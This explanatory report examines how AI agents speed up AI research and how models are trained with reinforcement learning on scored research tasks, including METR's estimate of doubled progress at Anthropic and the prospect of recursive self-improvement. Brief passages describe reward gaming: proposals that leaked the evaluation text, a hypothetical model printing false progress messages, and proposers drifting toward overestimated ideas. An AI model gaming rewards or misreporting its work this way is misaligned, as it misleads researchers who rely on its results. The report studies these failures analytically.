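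A high rating means that a hypothesis wins arguments judged by a language model. The hypothesis can still be false if the papers it relies on are wrong or if nobody has measured the decisive fact, so a laboratory test is much stronger evidence than a rating.

Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and several of them killed or weakened leukaemia cells in a dish. Many drugs that do this fail in patients, so the result supports further testing but does not show that the drugs would work as treatments.

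Co-Scientist also proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had already confirmed the same explanation in experiments they had not yet published, so this resembles a shadow evaluation in which Co-Scientist did well. However, the Imperial group had published a closely related finding in 2023, so the system had a smaller step to make. In both cases, scientists chose the question and did the experiments, and Co-Scientist did the work in between.

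### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Researchers at AI companies mostly give agents pieces of a project and keep control of the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents complete these pieces without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

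These rates are still too low for most whole projects. If an agent had an independent 46% chance of completing each of a project's five tasks, it would complete all five only 2% of the time. A researcher can avoid this problem by checking each result and repairing the failures, but then has to stay involved throughout.

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model. Monitoring is probably easier because people can often say in advance what a failing run looks like, whereas inference code has to be correct and fast under many conditions.

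TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates for broader stages of research: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure. A progress update is much easier to write than a conference paper, which may explain why the communication rate is higher than the shadow evaluations would suggest. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models.

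OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. That change alone could make agents seem to improve a lot. Suppose an agent always completes 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If 22% of its tasks were easy in March and 60% in October, its overall success rate would rise from about 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agent. A change in tasks could also hide improvement, since researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work. The rise is good evidence that agents are completing more of the work they receive, but a poor measure of how much the models have improved.

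Code that runs may still be scientifically wrong. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects, mostly in biology, in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update or replace research programs. One new program combined 15 quality checks and cut the time to process a large dataset from more than 15 hours to about 15 minutes. However, the agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct.

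In another of these projects, researchers tested a rewritten program for locating pieces of genetic code against the original. The two gave the same results for more than 99.8% of the pieces tested. A program for a new analysis has no original to compare with, so it needs some other test, and designing that test is often a research problem in itself.

The important ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the study, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea started to work only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training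 and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

These accounts rely on memory, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that emerged from a conversation. But they fit OpenAI's records of how researchers use agents. The company's earlier study, from September, sorted this use into six stages, from choosing a research direction to communicating the findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that high-level planning remained rare. Researchers also told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste", the ability to recognise which ideas are worth pursuing, although one had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

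OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In answer to separate questions, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing and 40% of its staff. For a team to produce as much with 40% fewer staff, agents would have to make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. But the choice was hypothetical, and nobody checked whether a smaller team with agents could do the same research.

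### Measuring whether research is faster

In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices. According to Infobae, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure how much researchers use the agents, not how useful the work is.

Anthropic has an index that tries to measure how much responsibility its models take in its AI research and development. According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A model leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. No task in the index ran entirely without people. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overestimated Claude's contribution would inflate the result. Even accurate ratings would not show how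 much Claude sped up the work.

A more direct measure is how quickly new models improve. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but this is weak evidence that progress has accelerated, because the two periods differ and OpenAI says its models score higher on its own version.

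Evidence from Anthropic suggests a much larger change. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In findings published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and that the August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

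METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If it is right, the other causes alone would have made the index rise only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

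Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model gave much higher estimates, saying they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls. Even sincere answers could be consistent with a doubling for the whole company, since doing about half of the work 12 times as fast would make the whole only 1.9 times faster.

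The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on the kind of judgement that the agents lacked in the shadow evaluations. METR also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released, and it was 1.7 without the newest of them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

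Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to know by how much. METR's access makes its estimate more credible than a company's own claim, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

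### Faster research and feedback

Even if the pace doubled once, further doublings would depend on recursive self-improvement, a term that people use in different ways. OpenAI applies it to any process in which AI speeds up the development of future AI, which is already happening if METR is right. The Indian Express uses it to mean an AI that designs and builds its successor without human help, which nobody has demonstrated. Two economists complain about this confusion in a note published by METR (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote, uses simple models to work out how AI may accelerate AI research.

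As in the economists' growth models, further acceleration depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose a company improves its AI in equal steps, the first step takes 12 months, and each step makes its research 1.5 times as fast. If every step requires the same amount of research, the second takes 8 months and the third a little over 5, and all the steps, however many there are, would fit within three years. But if each step requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, every step takes 12 months, so progress doesn't accelerate even though AI keeps speeding up research.

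METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing power or data would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, and it considers even faster acceleration a serious risk. It is not confident in this assessment, which changed several times as new information arrived. thezvi finds this alarming and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes agents will soon take over work they now do badly, including choosing research directions and recognising when an approach has failed.

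Human review may also slow the work down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026. If models approved more of each other's work instead, the company would depend on them to notice the kinds of mistakes that agents in the shadow evaluations failed to correct even after a reviewer pointed them out.

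## Training models on research tasks that a program can score

Chen and colleagues did not use their agents' scores to update the agents' own weights, but developers can train a model on such scores. To do this, they need an environment that can score thousands of attempts without human help and a rule that turns the scores into changes to the weights. The details of both affect which ideas the model learns to propose.

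### Turning a research problem into an environment

Si and colleagues built two environments. One is the speedrun task, and in the other the goal is to find a better way to train a small language model on mathematics problems.

| | Speedrun | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | A program that pretrains a small GPT-2 model | A program that trains a model of 1.5 billion weights by reinforcement learning |
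| Tools | An automated executor that writes and runs the code | The same executor |
| Time limit | 25 minutes on eight GPUs | A fixed time on one GPU |
| Protected evaluation | Fixed settings, with text supplied one piece at a time | Code in a separate file that the executor cannot open or change |
| Score | 1 divided by the final prediction error | Share of validation problems solved |

The original speedrun measures how long a program takes to reach a target error. Si and colleagues fixed the time and measured the error instead, so that all the runs in a round would take about the same time. They protected the evaluation because several proposals during early development had changed the small model in ways that gave it access to the text it was supposed to predict.

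The trained model only describes an idea in words. The executor then prompts a language model for ten versions of the code change. If a version cannot be inserted into the starting program, the language model receives the error log and can revise its code up to twice. The first version that can be inserted goes to a scheduler, which finds free GPUs and starts the experiment.

A change that fits can still crash, or do something different from what the idea described, so the score depends on both the idea and the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas, 84% of them ran in the mathematics environment and 90% in the speedrun. When GPT-5 implemented Claude's ideas, the figures were 42% and 78%.

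One of Claude's ideas was to reward answers that differ from other answers to the same problem, much like a method in a recent research paper. The small model scored only 19.2% on the mathematics problems with this method, compared with 48.0% with the starting program. The idea may be bad, the code may have been wrong, or the method may not suit such a short run, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

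### Rewards relative to a group

Si and colleagues trained their model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the training program compares each reward with the others in the group. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, give the formula for the result, which researchers call the advantage:

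advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

Suppose a model makes four proposals in the mathematics environment. Three of them run and score 0.48, 0.50 and 0.60, and the fourth crashes and scores 0. The mean is 0.395 and the standard deviation is about 0.233, so the advantages are 0.37, 0.45, 0.88 and −1.70. Training pushes the model away from the crashed proposal almost twice as strongly as it pushes it towards the best one. The first proposal also becomes more likely, although it only matched the starting program.

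If the fourth proposal had run and also scored 0.48, the advantages would have been −0.70, −0.30, 1.71 and −0.70, and only the best idea would have become more likely. A mediocre idea therefore gets a higher advantage when another proposal in its group crashes, and a model whose proposals often crash will learn to make safe ones.

### A better average without better ideas

Search did well in both of Si and colleagues' environments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the mathematics score from 48.0% to 69.4%. By the second round, it had found that a simpler update rule than GRPO worked better in this set-up. The rule dropped the usual limits on how far each update can go, and Claude then tuned the settings. The best student in a Stanford graduate course that used the same task as an assignment reached 68.8%. The lead of 0.6 percentage points is weak evidence that the search beat the student, because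 the search tried up to 500 ideas, and picking the highest score favors lucky results as well as good ideas.

In the speedrun, Claude Opus 4.5, which found the 19.7-minute program, kept finding better ideas through most of the ten rounds. Sonnet and GPT-5 stopped improving early.

When Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning, the average proposal improved but the best one did not, in both the mathematics and speedrun environments. With failed proposals counted as zero, the average mathematics score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of 256 proposals, and the average speedrun reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds of 128. The speedrun training could have used about 29,000 GPU-hours, at a little over three per proposal, compared with 2,700 for ten rounds of search.

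The model had also become repetitive. In the first round of the speedrun, 51 of the 128 proposals used one of two simple ideas, and by the last round 119 did. One idea was to average successive copies of the small model, and the other was to switch to a different method of keeping the numbers inside the network in a manageable range.

### How far crashes explain the result

The pressure to avoid crashes is even stronger in the speedrun than in the example with four proposals. The starting program's prediction error was 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the search lowered the error to 3.141, which gives a reward of 0.318. That idea gained 0.011 over the starting program, while a crash lost 0.307, about 27 times as much.

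Fewer crashes could account for the entire rise in the average reward. If every working proposal scored the same as the starting program, an average of 0.194 would mean that 63% of proposals ran, and 0.246 would mean that 80% did. Si and colleagues describe the change as a fall in the average error from 5.15 to 4.07, but these figures are almost exactly 1 divided by the average rewards. Those averages include the crashes, so the fall is not evidence that the working programs got better.

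The model's written reasoning before each idea quickly became shorter during training, which fits this explanation. Si and colleagues found that ideas were less likely to run when they followed longer reasoning, probably because they were more complicated.

The formula does not by itself favour a safe idea over a better one, since the best of the four proposals in the example still has the highest advantage. The number of times the model proposes an idea also matters. If 51 similar proposals each have an advantage of 0.4 and one unusual proposal has an advantage of 0.9, the similar ones together contribute more than 20 times as much to the update. The unusual idea may not appear in the next round.

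Models can also become repetitive when their reward does not depend on whether code runs. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, trained a model to suggest improvements to recommender systems, which choose the products or adverts that a user sees. A second model, the grader, set the reward by predicting how useful each suggestion would be. The suggestions became concentrated in a few families of methods, and more so when the grader was more accurate. The most common family made up 49% of suggestions with a grader that ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55% of the time, and 62.5% with one that did so 83% of the time. A more reliable executor might therefore not have been enough to keep the proposals varied in Si and colleagues' experiment.

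Si and colleagues tried three remedies in the mathematics environment, but stopped the tests early because they saw no clear gains:

- They added earlier proposals and their results to the prompt.
- They rewarded longer reasoning, which stopped it from shrinking, but the total reward no longer rose.
- They penalised proposals that shared many words with those of the previous round.

Zou and colleagues' results suggest a weakness in the third remedy. During training, measures of variety in wording changed by only 2 to 8%, while measures of variety in methods changed by 18 to 29%. A model can avoid a penalty on repeated words by describing the same method in different words.

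Their own remedy labels each suggestion with its family of methods and lowers the rewards for families that usually score well. The best suggestion from each family in a group keeps its full reward, so a strong idea isn't penalized because many weaker ones resemble it. In an industrial test, the remedy raised the success rate from 68% to 69% with one suggestion, and from 79% to 83% with three. The larger gain with three suggestions makes sense, because variety helps most when engineers can try more than one idea.

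### Training for the best result

Average reward is a poor target for someone who wants a single record-breaking solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the example of a GPU program that takes 2,000 microseconds. Cutting this to 1,900 might require a breakthrough, but ordinary training would give the two programs nearly the same reward. Their method, TTT-Discover, instead tries to increase

log(mean of e^(β × reward))

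where β sets how strongly the highest rewards count. In this method, the advantage becomes

advantage = e^(β × reward) / (group mean of e^(β × reward)) − 1

The method also subtracts a penalty when the model moves too far from its original behaviour.

With β = 10, the four proposals from the earlier example have advantages of −0.28, −0.12, 1.39 and −0.99, so only the best one becomes more likely. A crash can never have an advantage below −1, whereas a very good proposal in a large group can have one far above 1. Training becomes unstable if β is too large early on, and the advantages almost disappear if it is too small later, so the method adjusts β during training.

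TTT-Discover also builds on its earlier solutions instead of starting every attempt from scratch. It gives each earlier solution a priority of

Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Here Q is the best reward any attempt starting from this solution has reached, P is larger for solutions that rank highly themselves, n is the number of times the method has built on the solution, T is the total number of such attempts, and c is a constant. A solution the method has rarely built on gets a bonus, so a promising but slow program still has a chance to lead to a fast one.

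Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the two changes separately on a GPU program for an operation in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Every version made the same number of attempts.

| Training | Builds on earlier solutions | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| Best result (adjusted β) | No | 5,274 |
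| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Best result (adjusted β) | Yes | 1,203 |

The fastest human program took 1,371 microseconds. Building on earlier solutions made by far the largest difference. Training on average reward added very little, whether or not the model could build on earlier solutions. Training for the best result helped a lot, but only when the model could do so. Si and colleagues' training used average reward and started every proposal from the same program, so it resembles the second row. The comparison covers only one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might improve the weaker versions.

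Results on the other problems were good but uneven. The trained model's best program for the AlphaFold operation took less than half the time of the best human program on an older type of GPU, even though the reward had never included that type. On a second GPU task, the model did not beat the best human entry. It improved the best known bound in a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876. But 25,600 attempts by the same model without training had already reached 0.380906, so beating the earlier record did not require training. AlphaEvolve's result remained better on one of the two related inequalities.

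Outside experts reviewed some of the solutions. The organisers of the GPU contest said the program for the AlphaFold operation used much the same strategy as the best human entries but carried it out better. They also warned its lower numerical precision, which the contest allowed, could cause problems in real use. TTT-Discover also improved a program that removes noise from measurements of single cells, raising its benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT, pointed out that a better score on such a benchmark may not lead to new biological insights.

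The method works only when the reward can take many values. If a solution can only pass or fail, and no attempt has passed yet, there is no best attempt to learn from.

### Fast experiments and slow ones

In the speedrun environment, every experiment lasts equally long, but in research tasks one method may often run in a second and another in an hour. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) show that this difference in running time can bias what a model learns. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on contests from the website Kaggle, in which entrants write programs that make predictions from data. Many computers ran the model's programs at once, and the training program updated the weights as results came in.

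Yang and colleagues estimate how many results each type of program contributes as

number of results ≈ probability of proposing it × total time / running time

Suppose the model is equally likely to propose a one-minute program and a ten-minute one. According to the formula, the one-minute program contributes ten times as many results and so has ten times the influence on the weights. Yang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each update by the program's running time.

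The formula probably exaggerates the bias. If each computer took a new proposal whenever it finished the last one, the two programs would finish about equally often in the long run. Slow programs would still be at a disadvantage because some would hit the time limit and others would finish after the model had changed.

The bias appeared in a contest to predict which online requests for free pizza would succeed. Without the correction, the model soon produced only logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in under a second. With the correction, it produced slower methods that scored higher. The average running time still fell as training went on, so the correction reduced the bias toward fast programs but did not remove it.

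Yang and colleagues also gave partial credit for programs that failed. A program that failed completely received −10, and each completed step, such as loading the data or training a model, added 0.1. A program that worked received its actual score, usually between −1 and 1. Partial credit helps a weak model learn to write working programs, but the difference in score between a failing program and a working one is again much larger than the difference between a mediocre method and a good one.

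A separate, untrained copy of the model added the messages that marked each completed step. If the model being trained had written them, it could have learned to print "loaded data" without loading anything.

The trained model had the best result on 8 of 12 contests, compared with much larger models that did not learn from their attempts. On average, it did 22% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already an old model by then. The comparison favours the trained model. Its rewards came from the same test data that Yang and colleagues used for the final scores, and they reported the best of 128 attempts. They also chose only contests in which the untrained model could already produce a valid solution, and trained a separate copy for each. The results show that a small model can get much better at a task it practises for one to three days, but not that it became better at research in general.

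A slow experiment also uses up computing that could have gone to other experiments. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, charge each program for its running time:

adjusted reward = reward − ρ × running time

The rate ρ is an estimate, based on earlier attempts, of how much reward good programs earn per unit of time. A program's adjusted reward is its score minus ρ times the time it takes. Suppose one program scores 0.64 in one minute and another scores 0.70 in ten. If ρ is 0.02 per minute, the adjusted rewards are 0.62 and 0.50, so the fast program ranks higher. If ρ is 0.005, they are 0.635 and 0.65, and the slow program ranks higher.

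Tian and Yang report that this improved results by an average of 19.2% across 20 of 22 Kaggle tasks, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning given the same total time. Their method deliberately favors fast programs, whereas the earlier one tried to remove an accidental preference for them. Penalizing running time makes sense for a laboratory that wants steady progress from a limited budget, but one looking for a single exceptional method might prefer to allow slow experiments.

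### Chemistry questions with answers a program can check

When a model has to answer many different questions, average reward is a sensible target because users want each answer to be right. ether0, a chemistry model from the research organisation FutureHouse, is an example. Narayanan and colleagues trained it from Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion weights, using 640,730 problems. There are 18 types of task, which divide into 375 narrower ones. The answer is always a molecule or a reaction, written as a line of text. The main types include:

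| Task | Problems | How a program scores the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | 115,977 | A model predicts the solubility, and code checks the other requirements |
| Turn a chemical name into a structure | 74,994 | Code compares the structures |
| Work out the structure of a natural substance from its formula and source | 74,164 | Code checks that the answer is similar enough to the real molecule |
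| Find a reaction that makes a given molecule | 67,252 | Code checks that the ingredients are for sale, and a model predicts the product |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 61,205 | Code looks for an exact match |
| Choose a molecule by its smell, toxicity or other measured property | About 16,000 | Code compares the choice with the recorded answer |

Narayanan and colleagues call the problems experimentally grounded because they tried to use only molecules that chemists have made. However, nobody tests the new molecules that ether0 proposes during training. In the solubility tasks, a proposal earns the reward if a model predicts that it will dissolve better, so ether0 can learn that model's mistakes. Multiple-choice questions about measured properties make up only about 2.5% of the problems.

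At times, in up to 90% of the groups, all the attempts got the same reward, so the model could learn almost nothing from those groups. Narayanan and colleagues therefore kept a list of problems that had recently produced both right and wrong answers, and drew some of each round's problems from it. They dropped a problem from the list once all its answers got the same score.

The team first fine-tuned the model on 14,021 examples of chemical reasoning. They then made seven specialist copies and used reinforcement learning to train each on a different group of tasks. Next, they fine-tuned a single model on correct answers from the specialists. Finally, they trained this model on all the tasks with reinforcement learning, using 384 GPUs for four days. Some of the answers contained undesirable chemical groups that the original graders had not penalised, so the team filtered these out and later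 added a reward for better molecules.

ether0 had the highest accuracy on every type of question without multiple-choice options, compared with the general-purpose and chemistry models available in mid-2025. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. It also beat the average of four human contractors on the molecular design tasks, but they could use only a drawing program and could not look anything up.

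When predicting reactions, ether0 reached 70% accuracy after training on about 46,000 problems. The Molecular Transformer, a specialised model trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, reached 64.1%, and a version of it trained only on ether0's reaction data stayed below 30%. This suggests that a language model can learn chemistry from relatively few reactions, although ether0 also started with what Mistral Small had learned from its pretraining text.

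The test problems were new to ether0 but similar to those it had practised. Narayanan and colleagues do not expect it to do well on inorganic crystals like those the A-Lab makes. Training also removed ether0's ability to hold a conversation, and it did not learn to use tools, which chemists often need when designing molecules.

### What is known about the leading laboratories

Most detailed accounts of this kind of training come from university researchers and organisations like FutureHouse. These accounts show that it can work, but they are not evidence of how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind train their own models.

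Evidence about the leading laboratories is less direct. The demand for research environments suggests that they train models on such tasks, but it does not show how much of any particular model's training consists of them. OpenAI has not said how it will train GPT-Synopsys, and in 2025 Google DeepMind still described training on AlphaEvolve's results as a possible next step.

A laboratory's records of its own researchers working with agents could be especially valuable for training because they contain real research problems, the agents' attempts and people's corrections. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's estimates of its agents' success rates or Anthropic's index of Claude's share of research whether either company also trains on such records. To answer clearly, a company would have to specify which records it trained on and whether it used them as examples to imitate, tasks to practise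 or a source of rewards.

Zou and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, have published a method for learning from the histories of code repositories, which record each change engineers made to a program. They treated each change as a proposal and judged whether it helped by its measured effect or later use. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on successful changes. They then trained a grader on both successes and failures, and the grader supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning.

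In a test on an industrial recommender system, the model's first suggestion succeeded 68% of the time even without the remedy for repetitive ideas, compared with 32% for human experts and 31% for GPT-5.5. The model had learned from the history of the kind of system it was improving, an advantage that a general-purpose model would not have. A repository also leaves out many ideas that engineers tried and abandoned before saving their work. Research agents' records could include such failures, which is one reason a laboratory might want to train on those records.

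## Training models when experiments are too costly to run

The estimate by Lin and colleagues that scoring the proposals for one reinforcement-learning run would cost over $16 million assumes 100 updates, 32 starting situations per update, eight proposals for each situation and 45 GPU-hours per proposal:

100 × 32 × 8 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

The 300 experiments they ran to collect data were cheaper, averaging 14 GPU-hours each. At that average, the total would fall to about $5 million, still far more than most research groups could spend on one training run.

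Developers can replace the experiment with a prediction of its result or a judgement of the plan. Either takes far fewer resources, but training then pushes the model towards plans that score well, even when the score is wrong.

### Rewards from predicted results

Lin and colleagues' method, LM2LM, trains Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to propose better ways of training other language models. Only Qwen's weights change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol acts as a research world model, which predicts the result of an experiment so that nobody has to run it. When the researchers want to run a proposal, GPT-6 Astra turns it into working code.

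The researchers first ran 100 experiments and recorded what each one changed and how much it helped. Training then works as follows:

1. The proposer receives a task, which specifies a small model's design, size, training budget and standard recipe. It also sees a few earlier experiments on that task.
2. It makes eight proposals, such as a different schedule for the learning rate.
3. GPT-6 Sol reads the records and predicts each proposal's gain, the amount by which it would lower the small model's prediction error compared with the standard recipe.
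4. The predicted gains become rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the proposer's weights.
5. After 16, 40 and 64 updates, the researchers run between 31 and 38 of the proposals with the highest predictions and add the real results to the records.

The method divides each predicted gain by a typical value for the task so that tasks with large gains do not dominate. It also limits the reward to between −6 and 6. It ranks repeated proposals below new ones and gives a bonus to less common kinds of change, which should reduce the repetitiveness that Si and colleagues saw in their model.

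Over 96 updates, the proposer learned from about 24,600 proposals, of which the researchers ran only 100. They also saved money on the histories in step 1 because, as training went on, many of the "earlier experiments" that the proposer saw were its own past proposals with predicted results.

### Why high predictions are often overestimates

A predictor can be right on average and still push training in the wrong direction. Suppose that a proposer makes four proposals:

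| Proposal | True gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −2 |
| D | −2 | 4 |

The predicted and true gains both average 1. Training makes only D more likely, because D is the only proposal with an above-average predicted gain, even though its true gain is the lowest of the four. If the proposer ended up suggesting only D, the average predicted gain would rise from 1 to 4, while the average true gain would fall from 1 to −2.

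A proposal can get the highest prediction because it is good or because the predictor overestimates it, so the top predictions contain a disproportionate share of overestimates. Repetition makes this worse, because a predictor that misjudges a proposal will probably misjudge it in the same way next time, and the errors won't cancel out. This can happen without any intent to exploit the predictor.

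Lin and colleagues found a change like D. It altered how much text a small model called NanoChat processes before each weight update. The initial records contained no example of it, and GPT-6 Sol gave it a reward between 0.7 and 1.25, when the true value was about −1.46. At the start of training, around 30% of the proposals for NanoChat included the change. When the researchers never updated the records, its share rose to 79% by update 64. In LM2LM, the first round of real experiments included seven proposals with the change, and five of them made NanoChat worse. GPT-6 Sol then lowered the reward to −1.66, and the change's share fell to 8%.

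With fixed records, the predictor as a whole went from ordering 72% of proposal pairs correctly after 16 updates to 37% after 128, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. With updated records, the figure stayed between 61% and 69%. Because the two proposers had learned to suggest different things, Lin and colleagues also tested both sets of records on the same proposals. At update 96, GPT-6 Sol ordered 46% of the pairs correctly with the original records and 61% with the updated ones. The real results clearly helped, but a predictor that is right 61% of the time is still a weak guide to any single pair.

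Testing only the proposals with the highest predictions corrects overestimates but not underestimates. Proposal A is the best of the four, but its prediction is too low for anyone to test it. An idea that works for reasons nobody yet understands is also likely to get a low prediction and go untested, since nothing in the records or the predictor's general knowledge would suggest that it works.

### Gains that depend on one family of models

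After training the proposer on 40 tasks, the researchers tested it on the 10 held-out tasks. Seven of these involved autoregressive models, which predict the next piece of text, and three involved diffusion language models, which fill in hidden text. Each test case combined a held-out task with a history of real experiments. Every proposer generated four proposals per case, and the researchers ran them all.

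On the 60 autoregressive cases, the trained proposer's average gain was 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte, compared with 6.51 for GPT-6 Sol and −7.94 for Qwen3.8-27B before training. (A negative gain means the proposals made the small model worse.) The trained proposer also had the highest average on the diffusion tasks. However, 39% of its autoregressive proposals were still harmful, down from 70% before training.

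The proposer therefore did better than the model that supplied its rewards. This is possible because judging a proposal with records at hand can be easier than thinking of a good one. When GPT-6 Sol made the proposals itself with 300 records in its prompt, it averaged 6.15, no better than without the records. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on the 114 recorded proposals that had worked lowered the average to −22.95.

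The average of 17.06 hides large differences between the four families of small models in the test:

| Family | Test cases | Before training | GPT-6 Sol | LM2LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | −10.72 | 5.54 | 7.39 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 3.53 | 20.19 | 67.58 |
| NanoChat | 17 | −11.28 | −1.40 | −1.89 |
| Marin | 2 | −8.12 | 5.85 | 15.15 |

Qwen3 makes up a fifth of the cases but accounts for 79% of LM2LM's total gain. Without it, LM2LM's lead over GPT-6 Sol is much smaller, with an average of 4.42 against 3.09. On NanoChat, LM2LM's proposals slightly hurt performance on average, and none of the proposers found much improvement.

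Lin and colleagues also repeated the training without any Qwen3 tasks or records. The proposer still averaged 53.72 on Qwen3, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol, which was given records from the other families. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to a family the proposer was not trained on. But Qwen3 was the family where improvements were easiest to find, so the same test on another family might have gone less well.

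NanoChat may be the more relevant case for a commercial laboratory. Its standard recipe seems to leave little room for improvement, and a commercial recipe that engineers have tuned for years probably leaves little room too. The autoregressive models in the test were also small, with between 153 million and 486 million weights, and only two of the 60 cases used the largest size. A change that helps at this scale may do nothing for a model a thousand times as large.

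Chance matters less for the main comparison, since all the proposers faced the same test cases and the researchers ran hundreds of experiments. Repeated runs of a standard recipe had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 5.6 thousandths, depending on the task, and about half of LM2LM's proposals beat the recipe by more than twice the standard deviation for their task. Luck may matter more during training, because a single misleading record can have a large effect on what the model learns. In one version, the researchers chose which proposals to run at random instead of taking those with the highest predictions. One of the random picks, a replacement for part of OLMo's attention mechanism, happened to do well on its training task. GPT-6 Sol began to propose it more often, and it eventually appeared in 53% of the proposals for the held-out OLMo tasks, where it lost 16.4 thousandths on average.

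LM2LM cost about $56,100, including the real experiments, the predictions and the reinforcement learning. That is less than the $60,000 it cost to collect the 300 records for the comparison, and less than 1% of the $16 million in the original calculation. It produced a model that can suggest the next change to a small model's recipe. Lin and colleagues did not test whether that model could direct a longer project.

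### Correcting a weaker predictor

GPT-6 Sol is a stronger model than the proposer it helped to train, so some of what the proposer learned may be knowledge that GPT-6 Sol already had. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by making the predictor a fixed copy of the small model they were training. Their agents wrote programs for Kaggle contests, and the predictor read each program and estimated its score.

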